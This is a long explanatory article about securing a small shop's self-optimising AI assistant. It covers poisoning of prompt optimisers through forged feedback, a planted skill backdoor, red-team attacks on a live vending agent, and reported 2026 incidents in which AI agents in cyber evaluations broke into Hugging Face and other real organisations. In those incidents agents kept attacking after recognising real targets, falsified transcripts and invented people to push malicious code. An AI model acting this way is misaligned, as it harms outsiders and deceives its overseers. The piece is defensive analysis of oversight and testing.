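Sending harmful queries was not enough by itself to make the optimised prompts less safe. After the first batch, the optimiser rewrote the prompt to put safety first, although its instructions mentioned only helpfulness. Zhao and colleagues suspected that their helpfulness scorer also rewarded harmless answers, so they tried two scorers that separated the two qualities more cleanly. With either of those, the optimised prompts became considerably less safe. Nobody had tampered with the scoring in these runs. Only the choice of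 scorer differed, and an owner might easily make the same choice because "correctness" sounds like a sensible thing to reward.

The shop faces the same choice. A score for "customer's problem solved" is closer to correctness than to the first helpfulness score, because an assistant may get full marks for solving the problem by revealing someone else's address.

### Tampering with the feedback

The largest change under the ordinary helpfulness instruction came when the researchers replaced the helpfulness score with a measure of harm. The optimiser's instructions were still to improve helpfulness, but harmful answers now scored higher, so it rewrote the prompt to produce more of them. A different optimiser, Trace, gave almost the same result, with a rise of 0.45. An attacker who had taken over an outside scoring service could make the same swap. The score alone would give the owner very little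 to check, since 0.8 for helpfulness looks the same as 0.8 for harm. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose prompt optimisers, including GEPA, also raise harm scores when someone openly sets that as the goal.

Sending the shop a message is much easier than taking over a scoring service, so Zhao and colleagues tested a weaker attacker who writes forged feedback into the query. The optimiser receives queries, answers and scores together as text, and it can mistake a customer's words for the scorer's feedback. With forged approval of harmful answers, the highest attack success rate rose from 0.05 to 0.30.

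Their defence was to mark where each query begins and ends, so that the optimiser could tell the customer's text from the real feedback. This cut the change from 0.23 to 0.07 and did not lower the average helpfulness score. The marks take so little effort to add that every loop ought to include them. But the highest rate was still about twice the starting rate, and the researchers used the same forgery with and without the marks. An attacker who knew about the marks might find a way round them.

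Three features of the design affect how far these numbers apply to a real product. First, the measure takes the worst of 50 steps. Zhao and colleagues chose it because optimisation could stop at any point. That is reasonable for a warning, but a company releases one prompt and would usually pick it for its high score. Noise also inflates the maximum. If the true rate stayed at 7% and each measurement varied independently by about 1.5 points, roughly the sampling error with 300 queries, the highest of 50 measurements would be about 3 points too high on average. Some of the 0.07 that remained under the defence could be such noise. The same measure makes the first row of the table more convincing, because even the worst step there was safer than the starting prompt.

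The runs also got worse in different ways. When the researchers supplied the harm score, the attack success rate rose on 59% of steps. With forged feedback and the helpfulness score, it rose on only 44%, a smaller share than in the run with no attack. That pattern suggests the rate rose in a few large jumps, so the outcome would depend heavily on the step at which the owner stopped. The results give one figure per condition and don't show how much repeated runs would differ.

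The other limitation is the training data. No ordinary business receives only harmful queries, so the researchers repeated the attack with 90% of the queries from a mostly harmless collection, and the change was 0.10. They compared this with the −0.02 from the run without forged feedback. But that run used only harmful queries, which had prompted the optimiser to add safety instructions, and a mostly harmless sample might not have done so. The right comparison would be a run on the same mixture without forged feedback, which the reported results don't include, so an unknown part of the 0.10 may be unrelated to the attack.

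But an attacker could easily supply more than 10% of what an optimiser learns from. Suppose the shop has 300 honest conversations in a day, of which 15 go badly, and the optimiser studies only the failures. If an attacker adds 15 conversations designed to end badly, those make up under 5% of the day's traffic but half of the optimiser's sample.

### A planted rule that stays quiet

Ordinary safety tests may detect an attack that weakens every answer. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a less conspicuous attack in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*. The attacker submits tasks to an agent that writes its own skills, trying to make it record a rule that applies only when a later task contains a certain signal. Without the signal, the agent works normally. In their example, a financial auditing agent omits suspicious transactions from its reports whenever the signal is present.

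Lin and colleagues' simpler method, which revised the planted tasks according to whether the whole attack had worked, succeeded 28.8% of the time on average and failed completely in three of eight settings. Sometimes the agent never wrote the rule down, and sometimes it did but didn't load or follow it later. They report substantially better results from a method that identified where each attempt had failed.

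Their attacker also had advantages that a shop customer would lack. The attacker knew how the agent improved itself, could rehearse on a copy, and supplied both the planted tasks and their reference answers. A customer can write a message but can't give the shop's optimiser the right reply to it, unless the loop takes ratings or follow-up messages as the answer. The experiment is more worrying for a system that learns from public collections of tasks, where a contributor normally supplies both the task and the answer.

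### Entry points in a working product

A loop like the shop's has at least four places where someone could tamper with what the optimiser learns.

Conversation logs are the most exposed, since they contain whatever customers type. The first protection is to mark customer text, which has some support from outside prompt optimisation. *Enmo Safety* found that marking untrusted content as data, with no other safety instructions, cut successful injections on GPT-5.3-Codex from 18.0% to 12.0% without making the model more willing to help with harmful requests. The shop could also limit how many conversations from one account enter a training sample, and mix in conversations that went well. Reading the sample would help, but privacy rules may prevent it. Zhao and colleagues point out that a supplier which optimises prompts on its clients' data may see only overall results, not individual queries.

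Anyone can submit a user rating. A group of fraudsters could give five stars to every conversation that ended in an improper refund, and the simulated refund agent shows that a single sincere rating can do similar damage. The shop can make large-scale cheating harder by accepting ratings only from customers with a completed order and counting each customer once. Honest customers who like getting refunds could still skew the score, so it also needs a second source that customers don't control, such as the payment log.

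An outside scoring service matters most, because one compromised supplier can change every score at once. Zhao and colleagues suggest using several independent scorers and investigating when they disagree, although they did not test this. Rescoring a fixed set of examples, as Li does to detect a judge that has changed, would also help if the set included harmful requests and unsafe answers. A sudden high mark for an unsafe answer would give the shop a reason to stop the loop, but the shop might miss such a change if the set contained only polite questions about saucepans.

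Harmful text can also come from a public prompt library, when a developer copies a prompt or skill from it or lets an agent fetch one. The nearest evidence concerns software. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular public projects, 371 samples in all, and asked models to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model, Qwen3-235B, refused only 7.3% of them. When told to assess safety first, it refused 69.0%, which still let nearly a third through. A prompt is much shorter than a software project, so a person can read all of it before adopting it. The shop should also keep using the exact version it has read, because otherwise the library's owner, or someone who breaks into the owner's account, can replace the text later.

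Copying useful material also raises the question of whether its new use is authorised. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separate permission to store something from permission to let it influence later actions. The shop may keep a customer's message in its records without letting it become part of an instruction. Likewise, a rewritten prompt that scored well on refunds is useful there, but that score doesn't give permission to use it for the shop's payroll assistant.

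### Removing the influence afterwards

A rollback replaces the prompt but leaves the forged conversations in the log. If the optimiser draws on the same log the next night, it may make the same change to the prompt again. The poisoned material may also have reached other places by then, such as a set of worked examples, a judge's criteria or a second assistant that inherited the prompt.

Chen and colleagues found that research concentrates on keeping bad material out and containing its immediate effects, with little evidence on how to repair everything derived from it or whether the problem returns once the system starts learning again. The owner has to find every place where the influence could become active again, because an attacker needs only one route that works. To repair its system, the shop would have to delete the forged conversations, discard every prompt and example that came from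 them, and rerun the optimiser under supervision to check that the weakness doesn't come back.

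## What can go wrong when an attack generator reaches real systems?

The shop's own tests can do the same kind of damage as a fraudster. If an attack generator sends its messages to the live assistant, any refunds the assistant issues are real, and the conversations enter the log that the prompt optimiser reads that night. A test can also harm people who never agreed to take part, such as other customers or another company. The shop also has to store the successful attacks, and anyone who stole them could use them unchanged.

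### Damage to the system under test

OpenAI's GPT-Red has successfully attacked a working business, though a very small one. Its target was an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the agent and a simulated copy of it. GPT-Red could send attacks to the copy and see which tools it used in response. After revising its attacks against the copy, GPT-Red sent them to the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

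The attack worked, but the system still enforced its minimum price of $0.50. No similar limit blocked the order, which would lose at least $99.50 on each item sold.

OpenAI reports that it disclosed the weaknesses and that testing of new safeguards is under way. It doesn't say in its announcement whether Andon Labs agreed to the live attack beforehand, whether the cancelled order belonged to a real customer, or whether anyone restored it. These details matter little for a vending machine in the tester's own office, but in the shop's case they would determine who has to apologise and who pays.

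Attacks developed on the simulation also worked on the live agent. This suggests that a tester can do nearly all the searching on a copy and use the live system only for a few confirming attempts. But one agent and three goals are too few to show how often attacks carry over. A copy may also lack some of the real system's protections, such as a payment company's fraud checks, or some of its weaknesses.

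Suppose the shop sends 1,000 attacks to its live assistant instead of the copy. If 5% of them get a refund averaging $40, the assistant pays out $2,000. The shop can recover the money if the refunds went to accounts it had created for the test. But the log now contains 50 improper refunds that look like solved problems, and an optimiser that rewards solved problems will learn from them. To prevent this, the shop has to label test conversations and keep them out of the optimiser's sample.

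### Agents that attacked outsiders

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed that AI agents had attacked outsiders during tests. These were cyber evaluations, in which researchers ask a model to break into computers to measure how well it can do so. The model being tested is therefore the attacker, while the shop's assistant is the target of a separate attack generator. The incidents are still a useful comparison because both kinds of attacker are scored on success, run in large numbers without anyone watching each one, and often lack the usual safeguards.

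OpenAI's case involved ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must find and use a flaw in a piece of software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access. OpenAI left out the filters, system prompts and automatic review that protect its commercial products, to measure the models' full abilities. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but an unreleased research model did most of the damage. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

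Many of the agents had been working on tasks that may have been unsolvable. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out a separate investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Many already had the answer to their task, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to reject it because they hadn't found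 it in the intended way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's scoring program didn't check how answers were found, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

The agents' written reasoning also shows that many recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part and a few refused. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, said the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do (Fortune, 2026). He may be right about the motive, but Hugging Face still had to deal with stolen credentials.

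METR's counts are estimates. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, could not query the research model, and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR states that no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions, except where noted in the text.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Each model had to find secret information on a fictional network, and the prompt described the task as a simulation with no internet access. The models did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that worked on the tests.

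In four of the six runs, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the real company and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

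Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because its own prompt had misinformed the models. This explanation fits the research model better than it fits Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the company's systems were real but continued the attack.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately left internet access on. According to its *Incident Report*, this let agents download tools and made the test closer to what a human attacker could do. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of 122 tests across seven models, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several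 people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The 8% rate (10 of 122 runs) is a poor guide to other tests because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

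### How long it took to notice and stop

| Tester | Internet access | What exposed the problem | Time from attack to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents got past the block | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI | 8 days, and another day to link it to Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Open by mistake | A review of old transcripts | About 3 to 4 months for the earliest case |
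| AISI | Open on purpose | An alert about unusual outgoing data | Up to 3 days |

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing.

OpenAI had earlier chances to act. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. They took the service offline and added protections, and the cyber evaluations restarted on 7 July. The leaders in charge of that response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. Axios'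 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, and OpenAI accepts that some should have led to an earlier response.

Better detection would therefore have solved only part of the problem. The June alert worked, and people correctly identified its source, but they let the run continue. AISI responded much faster, stopping every run and isolating the machines within an hour of its alert.

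Reading a sample of transcripts would probably not have caught Anthropic's cases. Six bad runs among 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If a reviewer had read 500 runs picked at random, the chance of finding at least one of the six would have been

$$1-\left(1-\frac{6}{141{,}006}\right)^{500}\approx 0.02$$

Anthropic found them by searching all the runs for signs of internet access, but even a complete search can find the damage only after it has happened.

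All three organisations have since tightened their controls. OpenAI has restricted internet access and now requires automated monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. The most severe alerts reach staff at any hour, and staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI studied the incident closely while improving the monitoring, so it might do worse on unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

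Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised continuous monitoring and stricter checks on the companies that run tests for it. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also records a temporary halt in training.

AISI now requires a specific reason for giving an agent internet access, and is building monitoring that can block an action during a test. It has also studied the same behaviour in simulations, where no real maintainer has to catch the malicious code. It found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in these simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

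### What carries over to the shop

The shop's test is much less dangerous than any of these, because a generator that can only send chat messages to one assistant can't scan 9,000 targets. The harm it can do depends mostly on the assistant's tools. If an attack gets the assistant to email a customer or place an order with a supplier, it affects people outside the test, even though the generator has no access to those tools itself. The shop therefore has to restrict both the generator and the assistant during a test.

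In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that adding a commercial product's ordinary safeguards (its system prompt and surrounding software) could reduce a model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A generator with those safeguards would probably behave better than the agents did in July. But its owner may have to remove some of them, because a model that refuses to write attacks is useless as a generator, as Dreadnode found. The shop also can't rely on a system prompt as a barrier, since a prompt-rewriting loop may later change it.

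OpenAI and AISI both link the misbehaviour partly to tasks that had no permitted solution, or appeared to have none, although some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. If the shop's assistant has become good at refusing improper refunds, the generator testing it may face an impossible task on most days. The generator needs a fixed number of attempts and a way to report that it found nothing without losing marks.

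### Who should hold the attacks, and who should publish them

OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally and keeps it separate from the models it releases, so that outsiders can't use the skills it has learned. OECD's *OpenAI Develops Powerful Offensive AI 'GPT-Red' for Security Testing*, another AI-generated entry, classifies GPT-Red as a hazard and not an incident, because it has caused no reported harm but could plausibly do so if malicious people obtained it. Keeping GPT-Red internal also prevents outsiders from using it to check OpenAI's results or test their own products.

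Stored attacks need protection too. A file of messages that win refunds from the shop is useful to a thief who has no generator. Others can also reuse attack material that isn't cleaned up, as happened with accounts in AISI's tests. At OpenAI, agents from a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. After each test, the shop should cancel the accounts and passwords that the generator used, delete anything it left on other systems, and move the successful attacks to a store that only a few people can open.

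Dreadnode, whose agent attacked Meta's Llama Scout, was far more open. Without contacting Meta first, it published some of the model's harmful outputs word for word, including malicious code and steps for making chemicals. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the work was meant mainly "for awareness and research demonstration". He argued that the attack techniques were already public, and that the greater risk is that defenders fail to test their systems before attackers do. He acknowledged that an agent like his reduces the scripting skill an attacker needs. He hadn't checked whether later versions of Llama Scout fixed the weaknesses.

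The argument that the techniques are already public is a good reason to publish the kinds of attack and how often they worked, but a weaker reason to publish the outputs. The category and success rate are enough for a defender to learn that the model writes dangerous instructions, whereas the full text mostly helps someone who wants to follow them. The one good reason for others to see the full text is to check the judge's verdicts behind the 85% success rate, and a few trusted reviewers could do that without general publication.

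Security researchers often tell a product's maker about a flaw before they publish it. OpenAI did this on 6 July, when it told the software company JFrog about a flaw that the agents had found in a JFrog product. This practice suits AI models less well, because anyone can download an open model like Llama Scout, and a corrected version from Meta would not change the copies that other companies already run. Waiting for Meta's fix before publishing would therefore do less to protect those copies, so there is more reason to withhold material that works against them. AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have explored how far software disclosure methods can help with AI safeguards.

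Anthropic described each of its own incidents publicly, promised to release one lightly redacted transcript, and withheld the others to protect the organisations affected. The shop could do something similar if it found a weakness in the rented model as well as in its own prompt. It could send the full attack to the model's supplier, tell other customers what kind of attack to test for, and avoid publishing the wording while the attack still works.

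### Conditions for a safe test

The failures in these cases suggest what the shop should have in place before it starts its generator:

1. Written authority from each system's owner. The shop can authorise attacks on its own assistant, but the payment service and the delivery company's systems belong to others. If the test can reach them, the shop needs their agreement or has to replace them with stand-ins. The document should also say who tells affected people and who repairs any damage.
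2. A list of permitted targets that the network enforces. Anthropic's prompt stated that there was no internet access, but this didn't make it true. The list should use exact addresses, because an invented company can share its name with a real one. It should cover every service that the generator or the assistant can reach, since OpenAI found that blocking direct internet access wasn't enough when other connected services remained within reach.
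3. Dummy data and accounts. The generator should meet invented customers with invented orders, so that a successful cancellation affects nobody.
4. Limits on spending and on the rate of attempts. Software outside the assistant should enforce them, because a successful attack may persuade the assistant to ignore its instructions.
5. Live monitoring that the generator can't alter. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, so the shop also needs records from the network and the payment service.
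6. A named person who can stop the run. That person needs the authority to do so without first proving that something is wrong, and someone who understands why the run stopped must approve any restart.

The spending limit, the rate limit and the speed of the response all affect the possible loss. If the generator makes r attempts a minute, each attempt can cost at most c, and someone needs T minutes to stop the run, the most the shop can lose before it stops is

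$$L=\min(B,\; r\,T\,c)$$

where B is a fixed budget for the whole test. With four attempts a minute, a maximum refund of $40 and 30 minutes to respond, the loss without a budget could reach $4,800. Cutting the rate to one attempt a minute reduces this to $1,200. A budget of $200 caps the loss at $200 even if nobody responds. The formula covers only money, so it can't replace the target list or the dummy accounts. An email that gives away a customer's address costs the shop nothing to send.

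These conditions make a test less realistic, which is why AISI had left the internet open and switched off the filters. A very restricted test may miss attacks that depend on a real website or payment. The shop can reduce this problem by first searching for attacks on a closed copy. An employee can then try the few most serious ones on the live assistant, one at a time, using an account and order that belong to the shop.

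## What can a human reviewer catch, and which changes should need approval?

Suppose the shop's manager can spare four hours a week to supervise the loop. That isn't enough to read every attack, conversation and new prompt, so the manager has to decide what to read and which changes should wait for approval.

### Four things to review

The table compares the four things a person can usefully review. The costs are assumptions for a business of the shop's size, at two minutes per conversation.

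| Object of review | What it reveals | What it misses | Cost to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective and test data | A badly chosen goal, or a kind of customer missing from the tests | What the optimiser will write | Three hours, repeated every few months |
| Each change to the prompt | Deleted rules, copied answers, instructions to use a new tool | How the new text affects behaviour | Five minutes per change |
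| Conversations before and after the change | A difference in how the assistant treats customers | Rare cases, and planted rules that wait for a signal | 80 minutes for 20 conversations under each prompt |
| Results in use | Effects on real customers, including effects nobody thought to test | Customers who give up without complaining | Half an hour a week, plus any harm that happens first |

Reviewing the objective and test data takes the least effort per change, because one review covers every later version of the prompt. In Wahi's contract work, someone who compared a few dozen labels with the reviewers' original comments might have found the faulty conversion before the optimiser deleted the tax rules.

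Reading conversations works best when the reader doesn't know which prompt produced which reply. Even then, a sample of 20 conversations can easily miss uncommon failures. If a new prompt mishandles 10% of honest customers, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one mishandled customer, but if it mishandles 2%, the chance is only 33%.

### Why reading the new wording isn't enough

Wahi points out that copied examples, instructions about outside tools and changes to the output format are visible in the text of a prompt. A reviewer who compared the old and new prompts could have seen that the tax rules were missing and the stock passage was new.

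The effect of a sentence is harder to see. As Wahi notes, one line can change behaviour far more than a long addition, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose the shop's optimiser adds "Aim to settle every query in a single reply". A reviewer would probably read this as good service, but the assistant might follow it by immediately refunding doubtful claims that it would previously have passed to staff. The workflow that removed most of a coding agent's refusals looked just as harmless.

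An instruction can also depend on something outside the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of AI agents that damaged their users' files, gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but a person who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains. Similarly, a manager who approves "follow the current returns guide" also approves whatever someone writes in it next month. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action.

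Small edits also add up. The prompt for OpenAI's summariser grew from 13 words to more than 300 over five versions, and a reviewer who compared each version only with the one before might have accepted every change. The shop's manager should also compare each new prompt with the last version that a person read in full.

### 22 hours of reading for three hours of attacks

Attack transcripts are a bigger problem because there are so many. Dreadnode's agent ran 674 attacks on Llama Scout in about three hours. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each transcript, reading them all takes

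$$674\times 2 = 1{,}348 \text{ minutes} \approx 22 \text{ hours}$$

Two minutes per attack may be too low an estimate, because *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) reports 7,727 separate trials within those attacks. Reading all of the trials at two minutes each would take about 258 hours.

A random sample of 60 transcripts takes two hours. If k of the 674 transcripts show a particular problem, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

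$$1-\binom{674-k}{60}\Big/\binom{674}{60}$$

| Transcripts with the problem | Chance that the sample contains one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 7 (about 1%) | 48% |
| 34 (about 5%) | 96% |

So the sample would almost certainly include a common weakness and would probably miss one that appears only once or twice. If none of the 60 shows a particular problem, the reviewer can be fairly confident that it affects fewer than about 5% of the transcripts, but can't rule it out. The table also assumes that the reviewer recognises the problem every time it appears. If they recognise it only 40% of the time, the 96% falls to about 70%.

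Reviewing a sample of transcripts works better for checking the judge. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that judges can overstate severity or misclassify an answer. Their software lets a person correct a verdict and then recalculates the totals. If the judge is wrong about 10% of the transcripts, a sample of 60 will contain about six of its mistakes.

Their own results show why someone should do this. They report a success rate of 85%, but list only 401 full successes and 20 partial ones, which together make up 62% of the 674 attacks. The 85% seems to come from dividing 573 "findings" by 674. Of those findings, 152 are low severity, and removing them leaves 421, the total of full and partial successes. The 85% may therefore count as successes 152 attacks that the results list as refusals.

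The reviewer can also choose the sample to cover every combination of methods the agent used. Dreadnode's agent combined three kinds of attack with five settings for altering the wording. If it used all 15 combinations, the reviewer could read four transcripts from each, which would also make 60.

### How well people check a machine's work

Even when the sample is well chosen, how many problems a review catches depends on the reviewer. Reviewers may show what psychologists call automation bias, a tendency to rely too heavily on automated decisions. Recent experiments have measured how often people miss an AI system's mistakes.

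In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but still passed the automated checks, much as a bad prompt can pass the shop's tests. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, and participants could read the code, run it and question the agent. They still fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking the shop's manager "are you sure?" before each approval would add little.

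Knowledge of the subject seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The shop should probably choose a reviewer who knows refunds well over one who knows AI well.

Attention may also fade quickly after a warning. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the comparison is between different people. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairs, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reading catches more.

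In a much larger experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled every error. People corrected 82% of the errors that looked like misspellings or swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to apply the rules for what counts as a valid figure. By the same pattern, the shop's manager would be more likely to notice a refund limit of $400 that should be $40 than a new rule that conflicts with the returns policy.

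Beck and colleagues also randomly assigned workers to different conditions. Half had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. This made them reject fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect, perhaps because it was only £0.75. Workers who had earlier expressed favourable views of AI missed more errors, while sceptics rejected more correct figures. Because workers missed more errors when they had to supply corrections, a reviewer at the shop should be able to reject a change without writing a better one.

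Giving the reviewer an AI-written summary may not help either. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes an experiment with 29 professional developers. Those who started from an AI-written review focused on the places it mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), apparently describing the same experiment, adds that the AI reviews helped people find more minor problems, but didn't help them find more of the serious ones or save time. The manager could read the change before the summary.

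People don't always defer to a machine, though. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, cites a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another study, judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool, then gradually returned to their earlier practice. These findings suggest that the share of changes a reviewer accepts is a poor measure of review quality, which depends on whether the reviewer rejects the right ones.

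### When people approve too often

People reviewed only a handful of items in these experiments, but they may face hundreds at work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns of approval fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests begin to approve them without reading. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long run of approvals may reflect tiredness or deadlines more than growing trust.

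The study of damaged files found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't give enough information to judge. Some users accepted the risk of automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval fails.

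The best workplace evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. During that time, the company set out to double its output with AI. Proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Nearly all of that drop was in reviews with a written comment, which fell from 39% to 21% of all changes, while approvals without a comment held steady at about 50%.

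One remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its coding agent made 84% fewer approval requests once it could act freely inside a sandbox. Some products ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Similarly, the shop could have its optimiser submit one tested prompt a day instead of every edit.

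The shop also needs to know whether its reviewers are still reading. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on cases that are known to be wrong, and ensuring that overriding the system doesn't harm their careers. The manager could extend this training to daily work by adding a deliberately bad change to the queue every week or two and blocking its release whatever the reviewer decides. The share of these changes that reviewers catch would help the manager interpret an acceptance rate as high as Perpay's. The planted changes might also keep reviewers alert, but the experiment on hidden defects suggests that any effect could be brief.

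### Standards that change during the reading

Reading outputs also changes what reviewers want. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) introduced a tool that helps people build automated graders and asks them to mark some outputs by hand. In a qualitative study of the tool, people needed criteria to mark the outputs, but marking also helped them work out their criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen. The researchers called this criteria drift.

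The shop's manager might begin with the rule that a good reply follows the refund policy. After 30 conversations, the manager reads one in which the assistant follows the policy and refuses a late return from a customer whose husband, the intended recipient, has just died. The manager now wants a person to handle such cases, a rule nobody had written down because nobody had thought of it.

In *Should I stop writing prompts manually in favor of automated tools?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) use criteria drift to argue against automating too early. At the start of a project, the owner doesn't yet know what the score should measure. Writing a prompt by hand forces people to state their assumptions, and a team that skips this may never fully understand its own requirements. Husain and Shankar recommend that people read conversations and write open-ended notes on what went wrong. A language model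 can then use these notes to improve the prompt. They accept that optimisation can work well for final gains, once the team has a good set of tests.

They also argue that an optimiser can refine a prompt against known failures but can't discover new ones. That is less true when an attack generator supplies the optimiser with new test cases. But a generator can report only what its scorer counts as a failure, and no scorer at the shop would have flagged the polite refusal to the widow.

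Changing standards also carry a risk, because a manager who has read 200 curt replies may just get used to them. When the shop revises a criterion, it should write down the reason and re-mark some old conversations under the new standard, so that scores from before and after stay comparable.

### The case against waiting for a person

The evidence on human review also gives reasons not to rely on human approval. If people miss six in ten hidden defects while feeling confident, their approval may reassure the owner more than it protects customers. People are also inconsistent. *Man and machine* reports that one study of sentencing found that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's advice. A manager's exceptions at the shop could similarly favour some customers over others.

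There are also too few human reviewers to keep up. Wallace and colleagues describe existing approaches to red teaming as a bottleneck because they don't scale. Waiting for approval can be expensive too. If five people a day use a trick that gets a $40 refund, a two-week wait to approve the fix costs the shop $2,800.

The strongest evidence for this view comes from the same software company that cut back its human review. Over that period, the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the lost reviews had been catching many serious mistakes, these figures would probably show some sign of it. However, the measures miss incidents, some defects and code that is hard to maintain, as He and colleagues warn. The company had also replaced much of the human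 review with automated review, which rose from about 19% to 84% of changes. The result therefore suggests that a company can drop some human review without obvious damage, but it doesn't show which reviews are safe to drop.

A simple comparison helps with that question. Leaving aside good changes that a reviewer wrongly rejects, approval before release is worth its cost when

$$q\,r\,H > w + hD$$

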